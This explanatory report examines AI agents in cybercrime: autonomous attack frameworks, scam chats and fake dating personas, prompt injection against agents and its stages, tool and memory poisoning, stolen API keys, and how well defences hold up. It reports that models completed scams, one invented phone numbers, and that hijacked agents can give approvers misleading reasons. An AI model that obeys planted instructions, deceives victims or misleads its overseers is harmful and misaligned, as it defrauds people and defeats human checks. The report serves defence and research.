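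Sophos also obtained some of the operators' instructions, which show how they supervised the agents. One operator told an agent to stop guessing administrators' passwords and to try methods less likely to be noticed. The agent was pursuing its assigned objective, but in a way that could have exposed the whole operation, which illustrates why an attacker might keep watching. The instructions also included a request for the location of the backup servers, which matter to a ransomware group because a victim with intact backups has less reason to pay.

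Two other security companies, Gambit Security and CloudSEK, published analyses of Aur0ra. Gambit describes the attacks as semi-automated, which agrees with Sophos. But both companies apparently worked from the same exposed directory of files, so their reports don't count as two independent confirmations.

The group also used agents before its attacks. Sophos has high confidence that it used AI to test whether its tools could get past security software, and then gave similar technology to associates. In an account of one such testing framework, Sophos describes agents helping to write, test and revise the software, much as they would for a legitimate developer. A criminal who gets a better tool from an agent and then uses it by hand is more capable, but the attack is no more autonomous.

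### ARTEX and other public frameworks

The groups described so far mostly built their own scaffolding, but attackers can also download it. ARTEX, released in July 2026, is an open-source framework for penetration testing, in which a client pays someone to attack its systems and report the weaknesses. A user describes a goal in ordinary language, and a team of agents turns it into commands and runs them. ARTEX has no model of its own, so the user connects one from an outside provider.

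The FBI issued an advisory about ARTEX on 13 November 2026, and Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reprints most of it. Attackers had used the framework since at least August against organisations in finance, government, defence, healthcare and other sectors. They needed to do very little after setting the objective. Some intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours. In one series of attacks on South Korean financial institutions, the attackers stole the personal information of about 67,000 people.

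The FBI's three-hour figure may not be a separate measurement, because Microsoft had reported the same figure three weeks earlier for a single group, Storm-0940. Greig (2026), in *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents*, quotes Microsoft as saying that the three-hour time applied in multiple cases but that most of the group's targeting failed. Three hours is therefore the time for some of the successful attacks, which does not make it typical of ARTEX attacks.

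The group's best-known victim was ConnectWise, which makes IT management software. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) describes how the group abused a ConnectWise product's existing access to customers' Microsoft 365 systems, using ARTEX to speed up the attack. The FBI counted attempted sign-ins at more than 2,250 customers. Microsoft recorded 2,900 sign-in attempts per minute and more than 111,000 failed attempts on 11 October alone.

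Those numbers are weak evidence of autonomy. An ordinary script can repeat a sign-in thousands of times a minute, and nearly 98% of the activity consisted of responses from accounts that had already locked. The security company Huntress found its own data on the attack consistent with Microsoft's account, but its *AI, Scripts, Operator* describes "scripted tooling, steered by an operator". An agent's own contribution would be deciding what to try after a failure, which is hard to infer from the number of attempts.

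Amazon's security chief, CJ Moses, attributed more autonomy to the agents, arguing that tools like ARTEX have progressed from experiments to sustained operations that "run with minimal human intervention" (Greig, 2026, *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*). This can be true of the hours after an attacker sets the goal, even if the attacker could have interrupted the agents at any time.

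The FBI also warned that ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex attacks, although its best-documented users aren't beginners. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups that used it to speed up work they were already doing, including Salt Typhoon, an established Chinese hacking group. Hughes and colleagues found a similar pattern on criminal forums, where AI tools mostly saved time for people who already had the skills.

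ARTEX's developer withdrew it on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies and a commercial version remained available. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) reports a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels that were visible on the internet at some point between June and late November. About 90% of them first appeared after the withdrawal, which shows that the software kept spreading. The count doesn't show how many attackers there are, because the paper adds that some panels belong to researchers and legitimate testers.

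CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) lists four other frameworks like ARTEX, called Cairn, PentAGI, HexStrike and Cyber Strike AI. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had responded to numerous incidents involving such frameworks at federal agencies, local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. It found that the frameworks let attackers target more organisations, more quickly and along more paths, while using the same techniques and looking for the same flaws. In July, Sophos's technology chief, John Peterson, likewise said that what had changed in AI-assisted attacks was their speed (Sophos, 2026).

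Attack speed matters because defenders often rely on having time to respond. ARTEX produces a lot of suspicious traffic, which may well set off alarms, but an attack can be over before anyone has coordinated a response. The FBI announcement *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (5 December 2026) therefore advises organisations to automate the first steps of containment, such as cancelling stolen passwords and isolating affected machines, and to have staff review these steps afterwards rather than approve them beforehand.

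Little information about these attacks is public so far. The December announcement named no victims or culprits and mentioned no arrests (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). Stanton's *What is ARTEX?* (2026) found no evidence linking ARTEX to the string of technology outages in November, though some people had wondered whether it caused them.

### The steps that people keep

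The table shows who did the main work at each stage, as far as the published accounts reveal it.

| Case | Choosing a target | Finding a way in | Moving through the network | Taking data | Demanding money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion of at least 17 organisations | Operator set priorities, agent scanned | Both | Agent, with operator probably present | Agent | Agent set sums and wrote notes; no payment reported |
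| GTG-1002 | People | People chose the strategy, agent carried it out | Agent, with human corrections | Agent; people set priorities and reviewed | None (espionage) |
| GTG-20006 | People, with research by agents | Agents, under direction | Agents, under direction | Agents | None (espionage) |
| ShinyHunters affiliates | People, helped by automated searches | Mostly exposed or stolen credentials | Mostly agents | Mostly agents | People; no bargaining by agents reported |
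| Aur0ra | People | People | Agents | Not reported | People released the ransomware; negotiator not reported |
| ARTEX attacks | People set the objective | Agents | Agents | Agents | Not reported |

In every case, agents did much of the work inside the network and people had a say in the target. Someone has to want something from an attack, and saying what it is takes very little time, so an operator who has already automated the scanning would gain almost nothing by automating the choice of target too. That choice can be very broad, though. Anyone who had left a usable access code in an app could become a victim of the ShinyHunters affiliate who searched 1.8 million apps, and the affiliate didn't pick them one by one.

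In Aur0ra's case, people carried out the initial break-in, but ARTEX and GTG-20006's agents show that software can do much of this work. Aur0ra may have used people because the group already had the skills or a supply of stolen logins, so its choice isn't evidence that agents can't do it.

People probably keep other steps for themselves because a mistake would have serious consequences. Releasing ransomware takes little of the time in an intrusion, but it alerts the victim and the attackers can't undo it. If an agent releases it before finding the backups, it can ruin the group's chance of being paid. The same reasoning applies to the decisions in GTG-1002. In the labour model, supervision is worthwhile if it increases the success rate by a larger proportion than it increases the hours per attempt. As agents make fewer errors, supervision will be worthwhile for fewer decisions.

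Collecting the money has changed least. An agent can write a threatening note, but someone still has to persuade the victim that paying will help, receive the payment and launder it. Parts of this are already changing. In a case that the security company Sysdig documented in 2026, an agent found passwords, moved through a network and extorted the owner of a database without continuous human direction, according to Help AG, another security company. When a login failed, the agent found the cause and carried on within 31 seconds.

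## Fraud and illicit payments run by agents

Fraudsters deceive victims into paying or make payments in their name, whereas extortionists frighten victims into paying. A typical scam involves finding victims, making contact, building trust, opening accounts, collecting the money and hiding where it went. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?*, raises the possibility that agents will commit crimes persistently and on a large scale without human oversight. To commit fraud this way, agents would have to handle all six parts of a scam. So far they are strongest at the first three, which are mostly conversation. The other three still depend on people and financial companies.

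### The FBI's figures

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received more than a million complaints in 2025, and its annual report included a section on AI for the first time. AI featured in 22,364 of the complaints (about 2%), with losses of about $893 million (about 4% of the $20.877 billion total), according to SecureWorld's *AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025* (2026).

Investment fraud accounted for $632 million of the AI-linked losses. Businesses lost more than $30 million to fraudsters who impersonated executives or other trusted contacts, and romance and confidence scams cost $19 million. Faked voices and faces in online job interviews cost about $13 million, and fake distress calls in a relative's cloned voice cost more than $5 million.

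These figures include only cases in which the victim noticed AI and reported it, and victims mostly notice synthetic voices, images, video or text. SecureWorld therefore calls the $893 million a floor. The figure is probably too low, although some victims may blame AI wrongly. It also doesn't measure autonomy, because it can include a scam in which a person plays a cloned voice over the phone but misses one in which an agent chats with a victim for a month without being recognized as AI.

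### Finding victims and building trust

Cryptocurrency investment fraud cost victims $7.2 billion in the same FBI figures, more than a third of all losses. Much of it is romance baiting, in which scammers befriend or court someone online for weeks before steering them towards a fake investment. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders, most of them trafficking survivors whom criminal groups had forced to work in compounds in Southeast Asia. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff contacted strangers, picked out those who seemed wealthy and lonely, and built relationships with them from a script. The other 13% managed the operation, ran its technology, and took and laundered the victims' money.

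From late 2024, Gressel and colleagues also asked about AI, and all 34 insiders interviewed in that period reported using ChatGPT in their daily work. Workers pasted in messages to translate them, improve the tone or get a draft reply. Fewer than 35% described more automated methods, such as generating the opening messages or having one worker run several chats at once. Nobody described an agent that handled the whole trust-building stage. Insiders said the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than access to a model.

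If agents did that work, about 39 people could run a division that now needs 300. Growing the division beyond its present size would still take more time from senior staff, who take over each valuable victim when the money is at stake. Collecting imposes the same limit in the labour model.

To test whether an agent could do a scammer's trust-building, Gressel and colleagues had 22 volunteers chat with two partners on WhatsApp for seven days. The volunteers thought both partners were people, but one was an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Its scaffolding added typing errors and delays, kept summaries of earlier days, took it offline at night and restarted the chat after long silences. Both partners followed an agenda based on scammers' playbooks, and on the last day each asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The agent persuaded ten volunteers (46%), and the human partners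 persuaded four (18%). Volunteers also trusted the agent more, by a margin that would arise less than 1% of the time if there were no real difference.

This is good evidence that an agent can pass as a friend for a week, but weaker evidence about theft, since installing a free app costs nothing. The human partners had only six hours of training, and they recommended a puzzle app while the agent recommended a productivity app, which may have affected the result. The volunteers had also agreed to chat for at least 15 minutes a day, so the agent never had to persuade a stranger to talk to it.

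Ethical limits make it hard to run such experiments with high stakes. *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024) describes automated scam calls to volunteers who were given fictitious information to protect, because the researchers couldn't use the volunteers' own. Disclosing it therefore did the volunteers no harm. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) tested AI-written phishing emails on 108 older volunteers, and 11% fell for them. This shows how convincing the text was, but a person could have sent the same emails by hand.

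### A network of fake dating apps

In 2026, Anthropic disrupted a network of more than 20 dating apps where AI personas had taken over most of the conversation. The China-based studio behind the apps advertised them as fully human. Over two weeks in April, more than 4,700 personas running on Claude chatted with at least 25,000 people. They sent about 2.36 million messages, an average of fewer than 100 per person.

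The personas ran autonomously, with instructions never to reveal that they were automated, to deflect requests for video calls, and to move each conversation through fixed stages. Users bought coins in the app to pay for more messages and matches. The system also faked likes and profile visits, and tracked which users had begun to suspect a bot.

The studio still needed people to make the apps believable, so it mixed gig workers in with the personas, at about one worker to every three personas. The workers made live video calls and followed users back on social media, which the personas couldn't do. Another AI model suggested the workers' replies, so they only had to tap one of three options.

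The studio's instructions to Claude resembled those for an ordinary role-playing or companion app, and no single exchange showed the deception or the payments. Gressel and colleagues found similar difficulty detecting scams when they ran 250 synthetic romance-baiting conversations through three commercial content filters. The filters flagged some of the conversations, but every flag was a false alarm on a harmless message.

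Anthropic doesn't say how much money the users lost. The case shows that a scam can do without a skilled closer, the person who persuades a victim to hand over a large sum. Buying coins is a small, routine purchase that software can handle from start to finish, unlike talking someone into investing their savings.

### The cost of a scam conversation

By late 2026, cost had become a much weaker barrier, at least for short scams. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026) told ten current models to play a seller who gives away patio furniture but asks for a $70 delivery fee, or half of it, in advance. The instructions described the job plainly and didn't try to bypass the models' safeguards. In 1,200 simulated chats, 737 buyers (61%) paid in advance, typically by the third turn. The computing cost about 2.5 cents per payment.

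Grok 4.7 refused every time, but most of the other models rarely did. In 133 chats, a model recognised that it might be taking part in a scam and took the money anyway. One of these models reasoned, "I do intend to deliver". Instead of refusing, Claude Opus 5.5 usually dropped the scam by agreeing to payment on delivery.

The most resistant buyers wanted evidence that the seller was a real person they could find, and only 21% of them paid when the seller cooperated. Kimi K3 often met this demand by inventing a phone number. It did so in 16 chats with these buyers and was paid each time.

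The buyers were also language models, and in each chat the same model played both sides. Squire warns against treating the results as success rates against real people. The test shows that several widely available models will handle the chat with the buyer in a fraud on their own when asked. It left out the marketplace listing, the accounts and the movement of money. It also doesn't show that agents are now cheaper than forced labour for romance baiting, because a few messages about furniture cost far less than weeks of courtship.

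Agents that can hold conversations at low cost could also help people fighting fraud. "Scambaiters" pose as victims to waste scammers' time and gather intelligence about them. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) anticipates an arms race in which defenders use agents as decoys and scammers use agents to screen them out.

### Opening accounts

Scammers need accounts to reach victims and receive money, and platforms and banks try to check who opens them. A Russian-speaking group that Anthropic calls GTG-50020 had a "fraud account factory" to create such accounts. Bots filled in sign-up forms at exchanges and marketplaces, read the confirmation emails and went through automated identity checks, using commercial services to solve the puzzles meant to stop bots. The group saved the verified accounts for later use. It also lured people to fake verification sites, where they completed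 a genuine identity check and the group took over the result.

It is unclear how much of this needed an agent, since ordinary scripts can fill in forms and read an inbox. An agent would be most useful when a site changes its form or presents an unexpected question, because a script would usually fail. Anthropic doesn't report how many accounts the factory produced or what the group did with them.

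Video-call checks are harder to pass, but India's cybercrime coordination centre, I4C, has warned banks that deepfaked faces may get past them and account recovery systems, according to Outlook Money's *Centre Warns Of AI-Driven Identity Fraud Risks In Financial Sector*. Criminals can also buy identities. The workers in Gressel and colleagues' study often used social media and dating profiles set up with IDs that cost $70 to $100. At that price, automation saves money mainly for groups that need a great many accounts.

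### Collecting the money

An agent that can persuade a victim to make a payment doesn't need to defeat the bank's security, because the bank sees the right customer, password and device. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* identifies this as the reason that scams in which victims make the payment themselves are hard to detect. It also cites a US Senate investigation which found that the three largest banks behind the payment app Zelle reimbursed these victims only 12% of the time in 2023.

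In romance baiting, people still handle the task of persuading victims to send large sums. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that senior specialists always took over at this stage, because one mistake could waste weeks of work. The insiders also considered money laundering and running the fake investment sites too important to automate.

Attackers can also steal money by getting the victim's own systems to send it. In November 2026 CERT-In, India's national cybersecurity agency, warned of unauthorised payments at financial companies and at technology providers that handle government-linked payments or payouts to vendors. The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026) reports that attackers changed business records or approval relationships and then let the normal payment process run, so nothing raised an alert. CERT-In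 didn't say how much the attackers took or who they were. IANS's *CERT-In warns of AI-driven cyberattacks targeting payment systems across sectors* (2026) describes this method as a shift away from attacks on the software interfaces that send payments.

At the company with the payments agent, an attacker could do the equivalent by changing a supplier's bank details before the invoice arrives. The bookkeeper would approve the payment in good faith because everything on the screen would match. The approval step would stop the fraud only if somebody had separately checked the change to the supplier's record, and CERT-In found that attackers were exploiting weaknesses in this kind of independent verification.

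The agents' role in these payments is less clear than the headlines suggest. According to The Hacker News, CERT-In reported the use of agent frameworks as a separate finding and linked them to tasks such as finding exposed systems and adapting failed attacks. The connection is stronger in a related campaign that CERT-In calls Crafty Falcon. IANS's *CERT-In warns financial firms as AI-driven 'Crafty Falcon' cyberattacks escalate* (2026) reports that the attackers used public frameworks, including ARTEX, that could carry out large parts of an attack with minimal human intervention. The attackers often struck at weekends and on holidays, and returned to some firms that hadn't fully fixed their weaknesses. CERT-In also found that, in attacks on Indian financial companies, agent tools had cut the time from break-in to final damage from days to a few hours.

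Individual thefts ran to tens of millions of rupees. Ranjan (2026), in *MHA's I4C warns banks, fintech firms of AI-powered cyberattacks and machine-speed fraud*, reports that the attackers sent the money to "mule" accounts, which receive stolen money and pass it on, and then quickly moved or withdrew it through ordinary bank transfer systems. A bank could freeze the money at each mule account if it acted in time. The attackers also deleted transaction records, which makes the money slower to trace.

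### Cryptocurrency and smart contracts

An agent with its own cryptocurrency might not need mule accounts. In *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, Marino and Juels (2026) argue that such an agent poses dangers that an agent with a bank account doesn't. A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers maintain without a central authority. Any person or program with a pair of cryptographic keys can hold and send money on it. A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that can hold money and pay it out automatically when set conditions are met.

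Marino and Juels name three sources of harm:

- Autonomy, because no bank or government can freeze the agent's funds, reverse its payments or delete its contracts. (This is narrower than autonomy in the sense of acting without a new human decision.)
- Anonymity, because a blockchain address doesn't carry its owner's name, and services called mixers can make payments harder to trace.
- Automaticity, because a smart contract carries out a deal by itself, so that parties with no reason to trust each other can still do business.

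The main example is an agent whose owner tells it to increase their cryptocurrency holdings, and which responds by launching a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. The contract could keep attracting victims even after it was widely known to be a fraud. If the agent also ran on a decentralised network, it might be impossible to shut down either the agent or the contract. In this example the owner did not order the fraud, but a criminal could direct an agent to do the same thing.

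The example is hypothetical, although agents do already hold cryptocurrency. One called Terminal of Truths received some of a joke cryptocurrency and promoted it online, and its holdings rose above $1 million. A simple script with a private key can also hold money that no bank can freeze, but an agent can decide what to do with the money, such as whom to pay or when to move it.

The claim that nobody can freeze the funds is also too broad. It holds for Bitcoin, but the companies that issue the largest stablecoins (cryptocurrencies tied to the value of ordinary money) can freeze coins at a particular address. Criminals also normally have to convert the proceeds before they can spend them. Marino and Juels acknowledge that exchanges, cryptocurrency ATMs and companies that hold customers' keys can check identities and stop suspicious transactions. They also list ways around these controls, including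 exchanges that enforce the rules badly or operate in countries without any.

These checkpoints restrict a person more than they would an agent acting for itself. Someone who wants to buy a house with stolen cryptocurrency usually has to deal with a regulated firm. An agent seeking only more computing power could pay a supplier that accepts cryptocurrency, and might never need to convert the money.

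## Taking control of agents that belong to others

Criminals don't need their own agent if they can take over one that already has access to someone else's accounts. Such agents are becoming more valuable to attackers because their owners are giving them more ways to act. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) sorted 177,436 publicly available tools for agents by whether they read data, analyse it or change something, such as by editing a file, sending an email or moving money. Tools that change something rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Stein estimated use from downloads, which don't show how often agents ran a tool.

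### How an outsider's text becomes an order

The best-known way to take control of someone else's agent is prompt injection. It works because a language model receives its user's request, its standing instructions and the web pages or emails it is working on as one long piece of text. The scaffolding can label the source of each part, but nothing guarantees that the model will follow the labels.

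Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, a survey of research on attacks against agents, divide such attacks into stages. A typical prompt injection goes like this:

1. An outsider puts text where an agent is likely to find it, such as a web page, an email or a shared document.
2. The agent comes across the text while doing something its owner asked for.
3. The model treats part of the text as an instruction, or as a fact it can rely on.
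4. The agent uses one of its tools to do what the text calls for.
5. In some cases the effect outlasts the task, because the agent saves the text in its memory or passes it on to another agent.

The agent acts through its owner's accounts and permissions, so a bank or email provider sees an ordinary request from an authorised customer. The planted text can be a false statement rather than a command. A claim that a supplier has changed banks might be enough to mislead a payments agent, and a filter that checks for suspicious commands could easily miss it.

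In June 2025 researchers showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak data without the user clicking on anything in the email. The user only had to ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) classes this as a demonstration rather than realised harm, because nobody documented a customer who lost data. Stein cites other incidents that did cause losses, in which criminals manipulated agents into leaking sensitive information or transferring cryptocurrency worth hundreds of thousands of dollars.

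### An unwanted order of garlic bread

Suppose an office uses an agent to order lunch for 12 people every Friday. The agent reads restaurant menus online, chooses a restaurant and pays about 120 euros with the company's card. One restaurant has hidden a rule in its menu that group orders must include 40 portions of garlic bread at 5 euros each. If the agent follows the rule, the office pays an extra 200 euros.

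The trick works because the agent reads text written by a stranger, can spend the company's money, and can pay without approval. Changing any one of these would help. If the agent used only menus that a colleague had checked, it would never see the hidden line. If it could recommend a restaurant but not order, the worst result would be a strange recommendation. A 150-euro card limit would cap the waste at 30 euros. If the office manager had to confirm each order, they would probably question the garlic bread.

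The expected loss in a year is the number of orders multiplied by the chance that the agent reads a planted instruction, the chance that it follows the instruction, the chance that nobody stops it, and the money it can waste. As a made-up example, suppose there are 50 orders a year, one in ten involves a menu with the hidden line, the agent follows the line one time in five, and a manager catches 90% of bad orders.

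| Set-up | Chance that nobody stops a bad order | Most it can waste | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval step, no spending limit | 100% | €200 | €200 |
| Spending limit only | 100% | €30 | €30 |
| Approval step only | 10% | €200 | €20 |
| Both | 10% | €30 | €3 |
| Agent reads only checked menus | 100% | €200 | €0 |

The approval step cuts the loss by 90%, but the agent is just as easy to fool. If the manager confirms orders without reading them, the loss goes back to 200 euros. The figure for both measures together is a little optimistic, because the manager would probably miss an extra 30 euros on a lunch bill more often than an extra 200.

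The risk that an attacker will take control of an agent therefore depends on the agent's exposure and authority as well as its autonomy. Stein makes a similar distinction. An agent is more likely to encounter planted instructions if it uses the open web, and it can act on them only if it has suitable tools.

Greater autonomy can also expose an agent to more planted text, because an agent that works for hours without supervision usually reads far more than one that answers a single question. If one page in a hundred contained planted text, an agent that read three pages would have a 3% chance of encountering some, while an agent that read 300 would have a 95% chance. This added exposure is a better reason to expect more captures as autonomy rises than the missing approval step alone, since it applies even when a person checks the final result.

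### Tools, memory and other routes

Prompt injection is only one of eight classes of attack in Truong-Le and colleagues' survey. They collected 98 sources published up to July 2026, including academic papers, security advisories and incident reports, and found 284 distinct attacks. They classified each attack by the mechanism decisive to its success.

| Class of attack | Attacks found | How the outsider gains influence |
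|---|---|---|
| Tools and their connections | 70 | Tampers with a tool, or with the description an agent uses to choose it |
| Prompt injection and action hijacking | 57 | Hides instructions in material the agent reads |
| Skills and supply chain | 51 | Puts something malicious in an add-on or in software the agent depends on |
| Memory and retrieval poisoning | 34 | Plants material in the agent's memory or reference documents |
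| Computer use and coding agents | 24 | Exploits the agent's ability to run commands or operate a browser |
| Backdoors | 19 | Builds in behaviour that stays dormant until a trigger appears |
| Multi-agent attacks | 18 | Spreads malicious messages from one agent to another |
| Goals, tasks and planning | 11 | Redirects the agent's plan through steps that each look valid |

These counts show what researchers have written about, which may differ a lot from what criminals do. Deciding what counts as an attack and which class it belongs to also takes judgment. Two coders reviewed the sources separately and identified 367 attacks between them, but only 164 appeared on both lists. They agreed on the class for 79% of the shared attacks they could compare. A third step then settled the disagreements.

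Attacks on tools are hard to spot because the tool's code can be harmless. An agent chooses tools partly by reading their descriptions, so a misleading description can lead it to choose the wrong one. Some tools also behave properly during inspection and change later. A company that approves a tool only once, at installation, wouldn't notice the change.

Poisoned memory creates a similar delay. Of the 34 attacks on memory and reference documents, 31 take effect only when the agent later retrieves the planted material. If the lunch agent saved a note that this office always wants garlic bread, it might add some to orders from every restaurant, long after the original restaurant had removed the planted text from its menu. The agent could appear to behave normally in a test using the original menu, because the harm comes weeks later.

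### Stolen keys

Attackers who steal an API key don't need to fool an agent. According to Anthropic, they can sell the access in established markets or use computing power that somebody else pays for. The key also gives them cover, since the AI provider's records show its owner as the source of the activity.

Many owners expose their keys by accident in public code, phone apps or websites, which criminals search constantly. Others lose them when they try to buy cheap access. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that Anthropic calls GTG-50021 sold cheap access to Claude but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model. Its software also stole the customers' Anthropic logins, which the group sold to other resellers. In a related scheme, criminals put malware on customers' computers that kept looking for new logins. Cancelling a stolen key achieved little because the thieves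 could collect its replacement.

In the spring of 2026 a French-speaking activist, whom Anthropic tracks as GTG-50029, ran a month-long political hacking campaign entirely on stolen keys. The targets were European political parties, media organisations, think tanks and their software suppliers. The activist's software found exposed keys, checked that they worked and switched between them, so that its requests blended in with those of the keys' real owners. The activist got into at least 14 of the 42 targets. In one theft, the activist took about 140,000 records from a platform for managing political campaigns, and some of the records included people's political opinions.

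The activist then combined the stolen material with tens of millions of rows of older leaked data, including national health identifiers, and published a search service on the dark web. Users could search by name for people connected to the targeted political movement. Anthropic stresses that one person built the whole platform.

This campaign was directed misuse carried out with stolen keys. The keys saved money and made the activist harder to trace, but it isn't clear that the campaign depended on them. A paid account might have worked just as well until Anthropic noticed and banned it. The keys probably made a ban take longer, because banning a stolen key also cuts off an innocent customer.

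GTG-50020, the group with the fraud account factory, used prompt injection to get its keys. It had previously attacked hotel booking and financial technology platforms, and after stealing about 26 gigabytes in one attack, it sought $1.5 million to $2.5 million through extortion or sale. It then turned to the AI industry and fed malicious instructions into one AI vendor's automated test environment. The environment disclosed the credentials it held, including keys from several AI providers that the vendor used for its live products.

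All the conditions from the lunch example seem to have been present. The test environment processed material from outsiders and held keys with real authority, and Anthropic doesn't mention anyone having to approve their release. Test-only keys with a low spending limit would have been worth much less to the group.

The group switched its own attack software to the stolen keys and kept attacking both the vendor and unrelated targets. In a later campaign from the same servers, it attacked roughly 30 AI companies in about four days. It repeated one approach that worked, with small changes for each company. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the 30 attacks succeeded, so the figure is better evidence of how quickly the group could reuse a method than of how much damage it did.

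The group tried more than a dozen ways to get access to a Claude model that Anthropic hadn't released yet, and all of them failed. Anthropic states that all the stolen keys came from customers and that the group never got into Anthropic's own systems. But trying to reach the model through other companies made sense, because vendors and outside testers sometimes have access that the public lacks.

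### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, attackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, using one of its own AI tools in the process. It may be the largest financial theft ever.

The attack began in June, when an engineer on the team that runs Binance's wallets searched online for a popular AI coding tool and downloaded a tampered installer, according to Tom's Hardware's *$6 billion Binance heist began with fake job interviews*. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026), which is based on the exchange's incident report, describes how Binance detected the infection, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials. By then the attackers had learned what he was responsible for and whom he worked with.

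In September they contacted another engineer, who was looking for a new job, and posed as a company that didn't exist. After several interviews, including a video call with the supposed chief executive, he downloaded a coding test that contained malware. On 20 October the attackers used this engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to get into the systems of two wallet developers. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a script against the service that signs transfers from Binance's wallets. Within four minutes they had taken more than 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP. They then moved on to other cryptocurrencies, including bitcoin.

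Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published the next day, reported no evidence that any wallet's private key had leaked. The attackers apparently didn't need one, because they could submit withdrawals through Binance's own service. By 3 November, Binance and its partners had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the total. The FBI blames TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group, and North Korea denies it.

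In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, argues that the only new element of the attack was the victim's AI tool. The rest relied on familiar methods, such as a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad permission, and Segal says none of it required an AI model. Segal calls the hack the first large incident on public record to raise the question of what attackers can do with a victim's AI tools.

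Segal's view fits the published sequence of events, but it is hard to judge how much the tool contributed. It is unclear from the accounts whether the attackers tricked it with hidden instructions or simply used it from the engineer's computer, and whether it was an agent that took actions itself or an assistant that helped them find their way around. It might have saved them a few minutes or opened a route they would never have found.

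If the attackers used the tool by posing as the engineer, better resistance to prompt injection wouldn't have helped, because the tool was following an apparently authorised user. Binance would instead have needed to limit what any one engineer could access through the tool. The theft is strong evidence that a company's internal AI tools can help an intruder. It is weak evidence that the tools' autonomy made the loss larger, because the final step was a script that ran with stolen credentials.

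### How often hijacking succeeds in tests

Researchers measure hijacking by giving an agent an ordinary task and planting an instruction in something it has to read. AgentDojo, a widely used set of tests, has 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security cases. Kumar and colleagues explain that AgentDojo checks what changed in the simulated environment, so an agent fails only if it takes an action the attacker wanted, such as sending an email.

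The results depend heavily on how hard the testers try. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), the US AI Safety Institute used AgentDojo to test an agent built on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, while the best of the new attacks that a team of specialists wrote for that model succeeded 81% of the time. Trying each attack 25 times instead of once raised the average success rate on a group of tasks from 57% to 80%.

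Models from the same period can also differ greatly. In September 2025 the same institute, by then renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Agents running on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents running on the leading American models tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.

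Newer models seem to resist attacks better, at least against a single attempt. Anthropic published results from a test by the security company Gray Swan when it released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. A single attempt succeeded about 5% of the time, but at least one of ten succeeded in about a third of cases, and at least one of a hundred in more than 60%. If every attempt had an independent 5% chance, a hundred attempts would almost always produce a success. The measured rate was lower, which suggests that the model consistently resisted some attacks and remained weak against others. An attacker who can plant text on many websites or send many emails would care more about the result for a hundred attempts than for one.

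Greater capability doesn't guarantee the improvement. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Andy Zou and colleagues, 2025) reports on a public competition in which people made 1.8 million attempts to get agents running on 22 leading models to break their rules. More than 60,000 attempts succeeded, and how well a model resisted had little to do with its size or capability. Developers have since released several generations of models, so none of these results gives the success rate for agents in use in December 2026. They show, however, that a low rate means little without knowing who wrote the attacks and how many tries they had.

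### What defences achieve

Truong-Le and colleagues found 452 safeguards in the literature and 660 cases where a source paired a safeguard with a particular attack. Researchers had tested only 278 of these pairings. The safeguard gave strong protection in 32 of them (11.5%), meaning that it dealt with the attack's central mechanism and left the attack little chance of success. It gave partial protection in 107 (38.5%) and limited protection in 139 (50%).

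These proportions count each pairing once, however common the attack is, so they don't mean that a well-defended agent is safe 11.5% of the time. Some of the tests also come from researchers who were introducing a new attack and had an interest in showing that existing defences couldn't stop it. Researchers who introduce defences have the opposite incentive. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes how researchers attacked 12 published defences, adapting their methods to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported success rates close to zero.

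Of the safeguards in the survey, 86% try to keep malicious material away from the agent or to detect it. Filters can catch an obvious malicious instruction but often miss one that is indirect, reworded or spread over several messages. Only 48 safeguards, about 11%, try to limit the damage after the agent has been fooled, for example by isolating it, restricting its permissions or requiring a person's approval for sensitive actions.

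Containment doesn't depend on recognising the attack, so the spending limit in the lunch example works just as well against a new trick. Approval steps are less dependable, because a hijacked agent may also write the explanation that the approver reads. Truong-Le and colleagues warn that an agent can give a misleading reason for an action, or split it into several steps that look harmless. An approver would be better off checking the amount and the recipient in the payment system than reading the agent's summary.

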